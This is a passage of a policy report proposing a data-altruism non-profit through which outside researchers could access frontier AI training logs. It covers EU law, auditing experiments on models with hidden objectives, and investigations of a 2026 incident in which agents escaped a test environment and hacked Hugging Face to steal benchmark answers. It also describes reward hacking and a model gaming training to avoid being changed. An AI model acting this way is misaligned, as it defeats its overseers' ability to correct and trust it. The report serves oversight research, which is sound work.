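# Data altruism organisations as a model for giving independent researchers access to AI training logs

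## Data altruism and AI training logs

Data altruism is the voluntary sharing of data for public benefit, with no payment beyond the cost of sharing it. The term has a legal meaning in the European Union, where a non-profit body that handles such data can join a public register and use an official label. Legislators were thinking mainly of health, transport and climate data.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, hold a very different kind of data, the logs of the training itself. These logs record how a model came to behave as it does, and safety researchers outside the companies seldom see them. A non-profit modelled on Europe's data altruism organisations might hold the logs or arrange access to them. European law does not mention this use, so the idea is an analogy, and how well it fits depends on the details of both the law and the logs.

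### The Data Governance Act

The legal source for data altruism organisations is the European Union's *Data Governance Act* (2022), or DGA, Regulation (EU) 2022/868. The European Commission proposed it on 25 November 2020, according to Kamocki's workshop slides on the EU's data strategy. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional deal on 30 November 2021, according to Wired-Gov's *Promoting data sharing* (2021). The final text is dated 30 May 2022, entered into force that June, and has applied directly in every member state since 24 September 2023.

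The European Commission's *Data Governance Act explained* says that data sharing in the EU remains limited partly because people and companies do not trust whoever would receive their data, and partly because they lack the technical means. The Act therefore regulates the organisations that act as intermediaries between those who have data and those who want it. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) describes these as "intermediary functions in three different settings".

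Government bodies hold much data that they cannot simply publish, because it contains personal details, trade secrets, confidential statistical data or other people's intellectual property. The DGA sets conditions for letting others re-use such data but does not oblige any public body to allow it. The body can require anonymisation, or it can keep the data inside a secure processing environment, a controlled physical or virtual setting whose operator supervises every operation on the data, including export. It can also inspect a researcher's results and prohibit the use of any that would endanger third parties' rights and interests. These rules do not apply to AI companies' training logs, because the companies are not public bodies, but they are the DGA's most detailed rules on outsiders working with confidential material.

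A data intermediation service, typically a data marketplace, sets up commercial relationships between an open-ended number of people or companies with data and an open-ended number of users. The provider must notify a national authority before it starts, and it must stay neutral. It may charge for bringing the parties together, but it may not use the data for its own purposes.

The remaining setting is data altruism organisations, which the DGA regulates more lightly. Registration is voluntary, and a non-profit can collect donated data without it. The rules for commercial intermediaries do not apply to a non-profit collecting data for the general interest, unless it aims to establish marketplace-style commercial relationships. An altruism organisation may let third parties process the data and, unlike a commercial intermediary, may also process it for purposes it sets itself, so it could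 study AI training logs with its own staff. To register, it must meet several conditions, including legal independence from any for-profit entity.

The DGA may not survive as a separate law. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a plan to merge the DGA's provisions into the Data Act. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' position on 21 October 2026.

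### What counts as data altruism

Article 2(16) of the DGA defines data altruism as voluntary data sharing, based on consent or permission, for an objective of general interest and with no reward to the giver beyond costs.

Because sharing is voluntary, researchers cannot use these rules to compel a company to disclose its logs. Article 2 defines access as data use "without necessarily implying the transmission or downloading of data", so a developer could let researchers use its logs while keeping them on its own machines.

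The Data Governance Act (DGA) uses "consent" for personal data and "permission" for non-personal data. Only the data subject, the identifiable person to whom personal data relates, can give consent. The DGA takes its definition of consent from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Ruohonen and Mickelsson (2023), in a short academic review of the DGA, quote the core of that definition as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes". A data holder is a person or organisation, other than the data subject, with the legal right to grant access to data. The holder gives permission by granting users the right to process non-personal data.

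An AI developer would normally be the data holder for its training logs, but its permission would cover only the non-personal data in them. It could not donate other people's personal data on its own authority, and the DGA creates no new legal ground for processing such data. Summaries sometimes omit this distinction. For example, *Data altruism*, a page by the Czech telecoms regulator CTU, describes consent by "natural or legal persons" alike.

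The giver may recover only the costs of making the data available, but the definition does not limit what a company might pay towards the organisation that handles its data. The giver can also keep using the data. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that a company could offer an entire database for socially useful work and still exploit it commercially. It adds that many firms now compete more through what they do with data than through exclusive possession of it. This argument about competition is much weaker for training logs, because they record exactly what a firm did with its data.

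As for the general interest, the DGA's own examples are:

- healthcare
- combating climate change
- improving mobility
- developing, producing and disseminating official statistics
- improving public services
- public policy making
- scientific research in the general interest

AI safety is not on the list, but the words "such as" leave the list open, and recital 45, part of the explanatory preamble, adds that support for scientific research should count. Research into why a model misleads its users would therefore probably qualify. The answer could vary between member states, though, because the definition refers to objectives "as provided for in national law, where applicable". The same recital mentions machine learning as a use for donated data rather than a subject of research, because legislators wanted pools of data large enough for machine learning.

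AlgorithmWatch's *Data altruism* gives the example of OpenSchufa, a German project in which people shared their own credit scores so that two civil-society groups could investigate the methods of Schufa, the country's dominant credit-scoring company. Participants already had their scores, so the project did not need Schufa to donate anything. Chatbot users could donate their conversations in much the same way. But almost nobody outside the developer has a copy of the training logs, so the company under study has to donate them.

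### What a training run leaves behind

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of documents. After each batch, an algorithm measures the error, or loss. For a single fragment, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the fragment that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if *p* was one half and about 4.6 if *p* was one in a hundred. The algorithm then computes the gradient, the direction and strength of the correction for each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly.

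Later training stages turn this text predictor into an assistant or agent. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a scoring program gives each attempt a numerical reward. The scorer may run an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, or it may be another model trained on human ratings. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

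Every stage produces records, and "training log" here covers all of them.

| Record | What an outsider could learn from it | Why a developer guards it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | The settings of the run: the model's size and design, the size of each correction, how the scoring weighs several goals | They amount to the recipe, which a rival could copy without paying for the experiments behind it |
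| Loss and gradient curves | How smoothly training went, and where it became unstable | Read with the settings, they expose the scale and efficiency of the run |
| Data mixtures | Which sources went in and in what proportions, including any dangerous material or leaked test questions | They invite copyright and privacy claims, and good selection is hard-won know-how |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) | When a behaviour first appeared, since a researcher can run the model as it stood at that point | Whoever has a copy has the product, perhaps from before its safety training |
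| Reinforcement learning transcripts and rewards | What the model wrote and did in each attempt, and which conduct scored well | Tasks and scoring methods are expensive, rivals could train on the transcripts, and some may contain users' words |
| Human ratings | Which answers people preferred, and under what instructions | Raters or users may be identifiable, and the instructions are proprietary |
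| Incident notes | What staff saw going wrong, when they saw it and what they decided | They can create legal liability and embarrassment, and may describe security weaknesses |

Developers' general reasons for secrecy are well known. A post on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, accepts that developers have valid concerns about the privacy of users and of people in the training data, the security of the system, and the exposure of intellectual property. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that leading developers withheld training data because of legal and reputational risks as well as competition. Neither source discusses each kind of log separately, so applying their reasons to each kind is an inference, though a modest one.

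The records differ in sensitivity. A loss curve identifies nobody. A checkpoint is commercially sensitive because it may be worth much of what the model cost to train. Personal data is most likely to appear in the ratings, transcripts, data mixtures and incident notes. A developer could therefore release most configuration files and curves by permission alone, but the other records would need consent, another legal ground, or the removal of whatever identifies people.

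An intermediary could address some of the developer's fears better than others. A well-run secure environment can protect a trade secret while a researcher works with the logs. It offers much less protection against embarrassment, because a researcher who finds something damaging will want to publish it, and an intermediary that prevented publication would be of little use to anyone studying safety.

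### A non-profit between developer and researcher

The proposed training-log intermediary is a registered non-profit that manages external researchers' access to a developer's logs. The developer permits it to use certain records for safety research, and the intermediary either stores a copy or supervises access on the developer's machines. Researchers apply to the intermediary, work on the logs inside a secure processing environment, and take out only results that the intermediary has checked. The intermediary records who used the logs and for what purpose, and reports each year to a national authority. The developer would no longer choose each researcher, although it would still decide which purposes to allow and could withdraw its permission.

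Only part of this comes from the DGA's data altruism rules, which cover permission and its withdrawal, the limit to agreed purposes, the records of use and the annual report. The DGA's preamble mentions a secure processing environment as a possible safeguard for altruism organisations. The check on outgoing results comes from the public-sector rules, and having an intermediary choose among applicants is an addition.

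An organisation collecting AI training logs would also have far fewer donors. The DGA's drafters hoped for "sufficiently-sized data pools" built up from many contributions, in which no single donor matters much. Frontier training logs would come from a handful of companies, each giving records of great commercial value, and one company's refusal could remove a large share of what researchers want to study. An organisation that depended on these companies would have much more reason to keep its donors happy than one that collects step counts from a million phones.

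Nobody appears to have proposed a data altruism organisation for AI training logs. The nearest published ideas concern either a model's training data or its conversations with users. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public data trust, a legal vehicle for managing data collectively, whose trustees would control developers' access to training data and negotiate terms on the public's behalf. The institution is similar, but data would flow from the public to companies rather than from companies to researchers, and the aim is to give the public bargaining power.

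Several other proposals focus on records of people using AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) suggests that companies share chat logs with researchers through privacy-protecting tools such as data clean rooms, which are similar to secure processing environments. The Center for Humane Technology has been asking researchers which data they need on AI's psychological and social effects, so that it can suggest "new open and independent infrastructure" to supply it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats outside access to user logs as an unsolved problem. One difficulty is that a model's developer and the company that uses it in a product may each hold part of the record, and the logs could expose that company's business to outsiders. Training logs mostly avoid this problem because the developer made them before any product existed.

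*Open Problems* cites as inspiration the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires online platforms to give independent researchers access to data. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) found no comparable provision for researchers in the EU's AI Act. On that reading, outside researchers can get training logs only if the developer is willing to share them, and a voluntary scheme has to work within that limit.

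## What training logs can tell an outside researcher

An outside researcher can learn a lot about a model without knowing how its developer trained it. Researchers can ask the finished model thousands of questions and count how often it lies, treats two groups differently or helps with a cyberattack. If the developer also lets them observe the model's internal activity, they can sometimes detect things that its answers don't show.

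Outside researchers need logs to answer questions about what happened during training. Suppose a finished model cheats on programming tasks. A faulty scorer may have repeatedly rewarded cheating, or the model may have learned to cheat from its pretraining text. The cheating looks the same either way, but the developer would need to repair the scorer in the first case and filter the text in the second. Testing the model also can't show whether staff paused a training run when company policy required it.

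### Questions and records

For most safety questions a researcher needs only one or two kinds of record, and seldom needs a copy.

| Question | Record needed | Sensitivity | Least access that would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model lie, or can it do something dangerous? | None | Low | Enough queries to the finished model, sometimes with a view of its internal activity |
| Did a training run reward the misbehaviour? | Reinforcement learning transcripts with their rewards | High: they expose tasks and scoring methods, and may contain users' words | A search program that runs on the developer's machines and returns counts and a few redacted examples |
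| When did the misbehaviour first appear? | Checkpoints | Very high for a copy, much lower for queries | Questions sent to a series of checkpoints through an interface |
| Did the training data include a test? | The training data, with the data mixture | High: copyright, privacy and know-how | A search for the test's questions that returns only the matches |
| Did the developer follow its stated procedure? | Incident notes, configuration files and dated test results | High for reputation and legal liability, often lower for trade secrets | Supervised reading of the records for one release |
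| Would the behaviour disappear without certain data? | Data mixture, configuration files and a checkpoint | Very high | The developer repeats part of the training to the researcher's design and hands over the results |

These pairings are inferences from what each record contains, although some of the forms of access come from published proposals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts the sampling of checkpoints as black-box access, in which an evaluator sends queries and reads the answers without seeing the model's internals, so the weights can stay with the company. With sixteen checkpoints from one run, a researcher could find when a behaviour began in about four rounds of testing, halving the interval each time, as long as the behaviour persisted once it had appeared.

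A model trained on a benchmark's questions can score well from memory. An outsider with only the finished model can look for signs of this, such as whether it completes a test question word for word, but a model may have learned from a question without being able to reproduce it. Searching the training data is a much more reliable check, though it can still miss paraphrases and translations.

Checking whether a company followed its own procedures takes several kinds of information. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) sort an auditor's information into structural (such as safety policies), procedural (internal reports and control designs), operational (staff interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, code and monitoring systems). Their auditors work for the company and report to its board, but an outsider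 would need the same combination. With dated logs, a researcher can check both the policy, which sets out what should have happened, and the incident notes, which record what staff thought was happening. Gomez and colleagues conclude that technical information gives better assurance but poses a greater security risk.

### The auditing game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game, run as an experiment, that bears more directly on the value of training records than any other experiment. The researchers trained a language model to pursue an objective that it did not disclose when asked. They first trained it on text describing errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the text.

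Four teams that knew nothing about the objective or the training then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model through an interface and did not find it.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants access to training records, but the evidence is thin. Only one team worked without them. The successful teams also had the weights, and their methods included studying the network's internals and prompting the model for revealing answers, so the result does not show how much the data contributed. The data was unusually informative, since the experimenters had planted documents describing the errors the model would exploit. Ordinary training data contains no such explanation. The teams also lacked the wider set of logs, with rewards and incident notes, that an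 intermediary might offer.

Human auditing games are hard to repeat because a team that knows the answer cannot play again, so later researchers have used AI agents as the auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

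The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many fragments of text, which the target model then continued without the usual chat format. Tools for reading or altering the network's internal activity were less effective. They helped with some of the easier models but, on average, slightly reduced success with those trained more strictly against confessing.

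AuditBench offers indirect evidence that training logs could help auditors. None of its tools gave the agent any training data, so it does not measure the value of logs, but some of the successful tools worked by getting the model to reproduce material like its training data. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely detected this in ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the experimenters had implanted it. An auditor with the training conversations could have read about such users directly.

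The models that were hardest to audit had learned from demonstrations and then received the stricter training against confession. Average success across the tools was 22.2% on these models, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Yet the experimenters had implanted each behaviour with 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. The chance that ten conversations drawn at random include at least one demonstration is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. A reader would still have to recognise the behaviour, and no real developer would knowingly fill half a dataset with misconduct. But training records may be most useful for models whose behaviours are not found by testing the finished product. Sheshadri and colleagues did not compare reading the training data with testing the models, but doing so would take little effort because they have released both.

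### How much access is enough

Developers can reasonably ask whether each further kind of access is worth its risk. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, examined this question for three audit tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out the audit. They varied the size of the probe, the number of queries, and how much of the target model the probe could see, from the model's output alone to its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation).

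Success on two of the tasks was measured by AUROC, the probability that the probe rates, for example, a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Audit task | Models audited | Gain from deeper access | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
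| Detect a developer who reports the model's answer to a different query | 1,500 small classifiers | Output alone gave about 0.50; successive levels added 0.08, 0.06, almost nothing and 0.05 | Useful up to about 100 queries per model |
| Detect lies by a language model | Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights | The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13; each further layer added 0.01 or less | 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

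The lie-detection task shows diminishing returns most clearly. A probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. A probe given both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98, so deeper access could add little. But probes with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lie absent from their training data, and more access made them worse on some of these kinds.

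These results do not give developers a good reason to refuse training logs to researchers who can already see a hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues mention logs and training data only as material to which others could extend their method. Neighbouring hidden layers in one network probably contain much the same information, whereas a record of rewards shows what the training encouraged. That record could have little value, but these experiments cannot show that.

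Their broader recommendation is that rules on auditing should specify access, data and computing power together, because a shortage of one can waste the others. This applies well to an intermediary. An archive of transcripts would be of little use to a university group that could not afford to search it.

### Tracing misbehaviour to a training run

The case for logs is clearest after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Later that month METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI systems for dangerous abilities, published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. In it, METR recommends that AI companies log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead,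 or at least review, investigations of the worst ones.

METR's questions go beyond what the agents did. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports, investigators should ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. To answer them, METR wants investigators to be able to:

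- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts of the relevant incidents, or reconstruct them in the original environments
- interview staff
- run classifiers over the training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training

For an even more thorough investigation, METR suggests ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and observe how the resulting model differs. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

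Much of the tracing is arithmetic on transcripts and rewards. In one common form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm strengthens whatever scored above the average for a group of attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard programming task. Six are honest but fail and score 0, while two tamper with the test and score 1. The average is 0.25, so the algorithm pushes the model towards each cheating attempt with a strength of 0.75 and away from each honest one with a strength of 0.25, even though nobody intended to reward cheating.

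An investigator with the logs could look for this pattern directly by using a classifier to flag attempts that resemble the incident, then comparing their rewards with those of other attempts at the same tasks. If the flagged attempts usually scored higher, the run encouraged the misbehaviour. Testing successive checkpoints could then show whether the behaviour became more common after those tasks entered the training. An ablation would be the strongest check, because a behaviour can become more common during a run for unrelated reasons, but it is also the most expensive, and probably only the developer could carry it out at full scale.

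Researchers cannot recover the rewards given during training from the finished model or from a transcript of the incident. METR's investigation at OpenAI, described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concentrated on a single week and excluded earlier incidents from training, according to the extract that beSpacific (2026) reposted. METR could therefore do little to answer the question about particular training runs.

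### Reasoning during training

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and training transcripts can include it. This reasoning may be among the most valuable parts of a log because it can contain hints about a model's motives that do not appear in the answer or the score.

Suppose a model believes one answer is right but thinks the scorer expects a different one. It gives the expected answer because it reasons that training will then change it less.

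Someone who saw only the answer and its score would probably take this for a routine success. Testing the finished model probably wouldn't uncover the reasoning either, since it concerned the effects of training. Even the full text might leave the model's motive unclear. If the developer alone could read that text, outsiders would have to trust the developer's judgement of the episode.

Such a model might be protecting a goal that its developer wanted, such as honesty, but it could use the same reasoning to protect a bad one.

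A model that behaves well in training partly to avoid being changed will earn high rewards. A researcher would need to see its reasoning to tell this apart from ordinary good behaviour, so a developer that shared scores and final answers but removed the reasoning would be withholding the most important evidence on this question. However, written reasoning is not a reliable account of why a model acted. Anthropic's alignment researchers say they treat it cautiously for this reason, and also look at what the model seemed to believe, what alternatives it had, and how its behaviour changed in similar runs or ablations.

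### Published access levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is one of two proposals from January 2026 that try to standardise what outside evaluators receive. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The paper recommends AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. At AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

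They say auditors should be able to examine training processes, model internals, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. The depth would depend on the audit's scope and the level of assurance. Where material is too sensitive to share, they suggest that part of the audit team might read it on the company's premises, or that an AI system might summarise it.

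Charnock and colleagues instead classify what an evaluator can see and do. At level AL1, evaluators get black-box access and minimal information. AL2 adds limited views of the model's internals and substantial information, and AL3 gives full access to the internals and comprehensive information. They grade information about training data on a separate scale. In a minimal disclosure, a company names the topics and sources it excluded. A substantial disclosure includes the proportion of data with dangerous uses, and a comprehensive one gives the full composition of the dataset and lets evaluators query it under controls.

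The scheme covers training logs only in part. It lists checkpoints and raw reasoning traces under black-box access, and searches of the data under the comprehensive level. It omits reinforcement learning transcripts with their rewards, which are the records an investigator would most want after an incident. This is probably because Charnock and colleagues designed the scheme for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which test what a model can do rather than how it came to do it. An intermediary for training logs could borrow the scheme's vocabulary but would have to add entries for rewards, incident notes and configuration files.

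Researchers also need access for long enough to do their work. Charnock and colleagues note that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. Even 20 days would be short for the kind of investigation METR describes.

### Size, ambiguity and gaps

A developer could accept all this and still argue that sharing logs creates a security risk for little benefit, because logs are too large to read, too ambiguous to interpret and too incomplete to trust.

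The size of the logs is the easiest of these problems to solve. The Hugging Face attack alone involved about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and a training run can produce far more material than that. But researchers can read a random sample instead of the whole log. If a fraction *q* of transcripts show some behaviour, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A researcher would need a sample of about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a behaviour that occurs in one of every 10,000 transcripts. That is too many for a person to read, but a language model could screen them.

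When misconduct is rare, a classifier that screens transcripts for it can return mostly false alarms. If 100 transcripts in a million show real misconduct, a classifier that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest would return about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged transcript in a hundred would show misconduct. A second check with the same error rate would cut the false alarms to about 100, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first classifier's. A count from a single classifier could therefore be badly misleading. Researchers need to read at least some of the flagged transcripts themselves, which is an argument against an intermediary that releases only totals.

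Ambiguity is harder to deal with, and AuditBench gives the developer's argument some support. Agents that could consult summaries of 50 test conversations between another program and the target model succeeded in 30.9% of runs, compared with 35.5% for agents with chat alone. Those that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and many used their questions to pursue theories taken from the summaries. The summaries plainly described how one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents mistook this for sycophancy. With another model, which deferred to users even when they were wrong, the summaries raised detection from 17 of 64 runs to 41. Extra records seem to help when they bear on the right question and distract otherwise, which favours requests that start from a specific question over the release of a whole archive.

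Researchers may also mistake an accident for malice. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not establish that a model is misaligned, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has largely turned up benign explanations. The post recommends further investigation, which it calls model forensics. A company may fear headlines based on a few alarming lines, but logs can provide evidence against misalignment as well as for it. If the rewards show that cheating was the only way to score on a badly designed task, the task is at least partly at fault.

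Incomplete logs weaken some conclusions much more than others. A single genuine transcript in which cheating earned full marks is enough to show that the scorer rewarded cheating at least once. Researchers would need some proof that the logs are genuine and complete before they could conclude that a training run was free of problems, because even a hundred thousand clean transcripts are very weak evidence if the developer chose which ones to share. Without that proof, they could report only what they found, how much of the run they searched and who selected the sample.

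## How outsiders obtain records now, by invitation and by law

Nearly all outside access to a frontier developer's training records comes by invitation. The developer chooses whom to invite, agrees on the questions with them, and usually checks what they plan to publish. Laws in the EU and California require developers to tell public authorities certain things about their models, but give independent researchers very little access. An intermediary for training logs would have to improve on both routes, mainly in who decides which researchers get access, what they see, and who controls what they publish.

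### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented invitation followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, sent three researchers to OpenAI's offices, where they worked for six days in all. The visit was originally planned for two days at the end of July. In each of two early reports, the researchers raised questions about the data, and both times OpenAI invited them back for two more days.

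The extra visits improved the evidence considerably. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it ran a much simpler search for any agent that had used the agents' main message board, and supplied 1,196 transcripts. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' written reasoning.

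The researchers also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, which they used to check whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. On this evidence, the transcripts included the agents that wrote well over 95% of the messages, but gaps within individual transcripts meant that they captured only a little over 90% of the activity. Researchers who received only the transcripts could not have run this check, because it required a second record of the same events.

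Reading so much text took a lot of computing, so OpenAI gave the researchers free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000, and raised their rate limit tenfold. The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, did most of the reading. It made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The researchers did not notice it lying, but could not rule this out. It would help if an intermediary let researchers search one developer's logs with another developer's model, even if the logs stay on the first developer's machines.

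The agreement limited the researchers to seven questions. Six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement left out three subjects that METR had recommended only a day earlier for such investigations: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

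The most important omission for anyone interested in training logs was training itself. OpenAI disclosed at a security conference in August that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, but the researchers could not investigate those months. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the main model behind the attack. That model, an internal research system, accounted for about 95% of the agents, and the researchers could not query it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous system, but it meant no outsider could rerun the model to see what changed its behaviour.

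OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The researchers quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in their private report to the company. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text said so.

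METR and Redwood called the arrangement "an excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI for sharing data and making staff available during a busy period. METR stands by its conclusions, but it disclosed that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. An invitation can therefore soften a report even before the host redacts anything.

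Goyal and colleagues cite the small team, the fixed questions and the redaction rights as evidence that nobody has settled how much authority an auditor should have, even after a serious incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's own report covered the period before the attack and the days after it, but left out the specific prompt the company had given the agents. METR had not seen that report before publication and had no mandate to check it. The public therefore has only the company's account of most of what happened outside the agreed dates.

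### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for weeks or months, with some of the access that employees have. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argued for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Companies also use models internally long before release, and how dangerous this is depends partly on a company's monitoring and procedures.

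Companies had experimented with deeper access before the attack. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. In September 2026 companies promised much broader access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes commitments by frontier companies to give evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, and warns that these commitments may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or companies ignore their findings.

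Anthropic announced the start of its programme in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

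OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the company's description of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in detail.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Training records on offer |
|---|---|---|
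| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of interventions in training |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs | Information from inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints it can query, transcripts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records |
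| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |

METR's assignment is the closest thing yet to an outside study of a frontier model's training logs. Within the chosen training run, METR would set its own priorities, search the records and test its suspicions on checkpoints. It could therefore study how misbehaviour arises in training, which the July agreement excluded. But OpenAI chose the run, and its announcement describes plans rather than completed work.

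Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI also depends heavily on logs. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months. One claim the team will check is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer.

Some researchers think the programme is much too small. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. "Nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system, Von Arx added. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations,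 that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list.

The complaint about Slack is important because when a training run goes wrong, staff probably discuss it in chat well before anyone writes a formal incident note, if anyone ever does. An assessor who reads only the formal records may learn what the company decided but not what worried the people involved. An intermediary would face the same problem, since a developer is even less likely to donate its employees' conversations than to let a few visitors read them.

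Transluce wrote that its six-week pilot was "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant requests for further material. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. An intermediary could do the same with almost no extra work, and developers would find it harder to refuse reasonable requests if their refusals were public.

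Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors, since nobody had forced the company to invite them, but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Both points seem right. The small number of places limits independent research more than the terms do. A university group with a good question about reward records has no standing procedure for applying to use them.

### Who controls the findings

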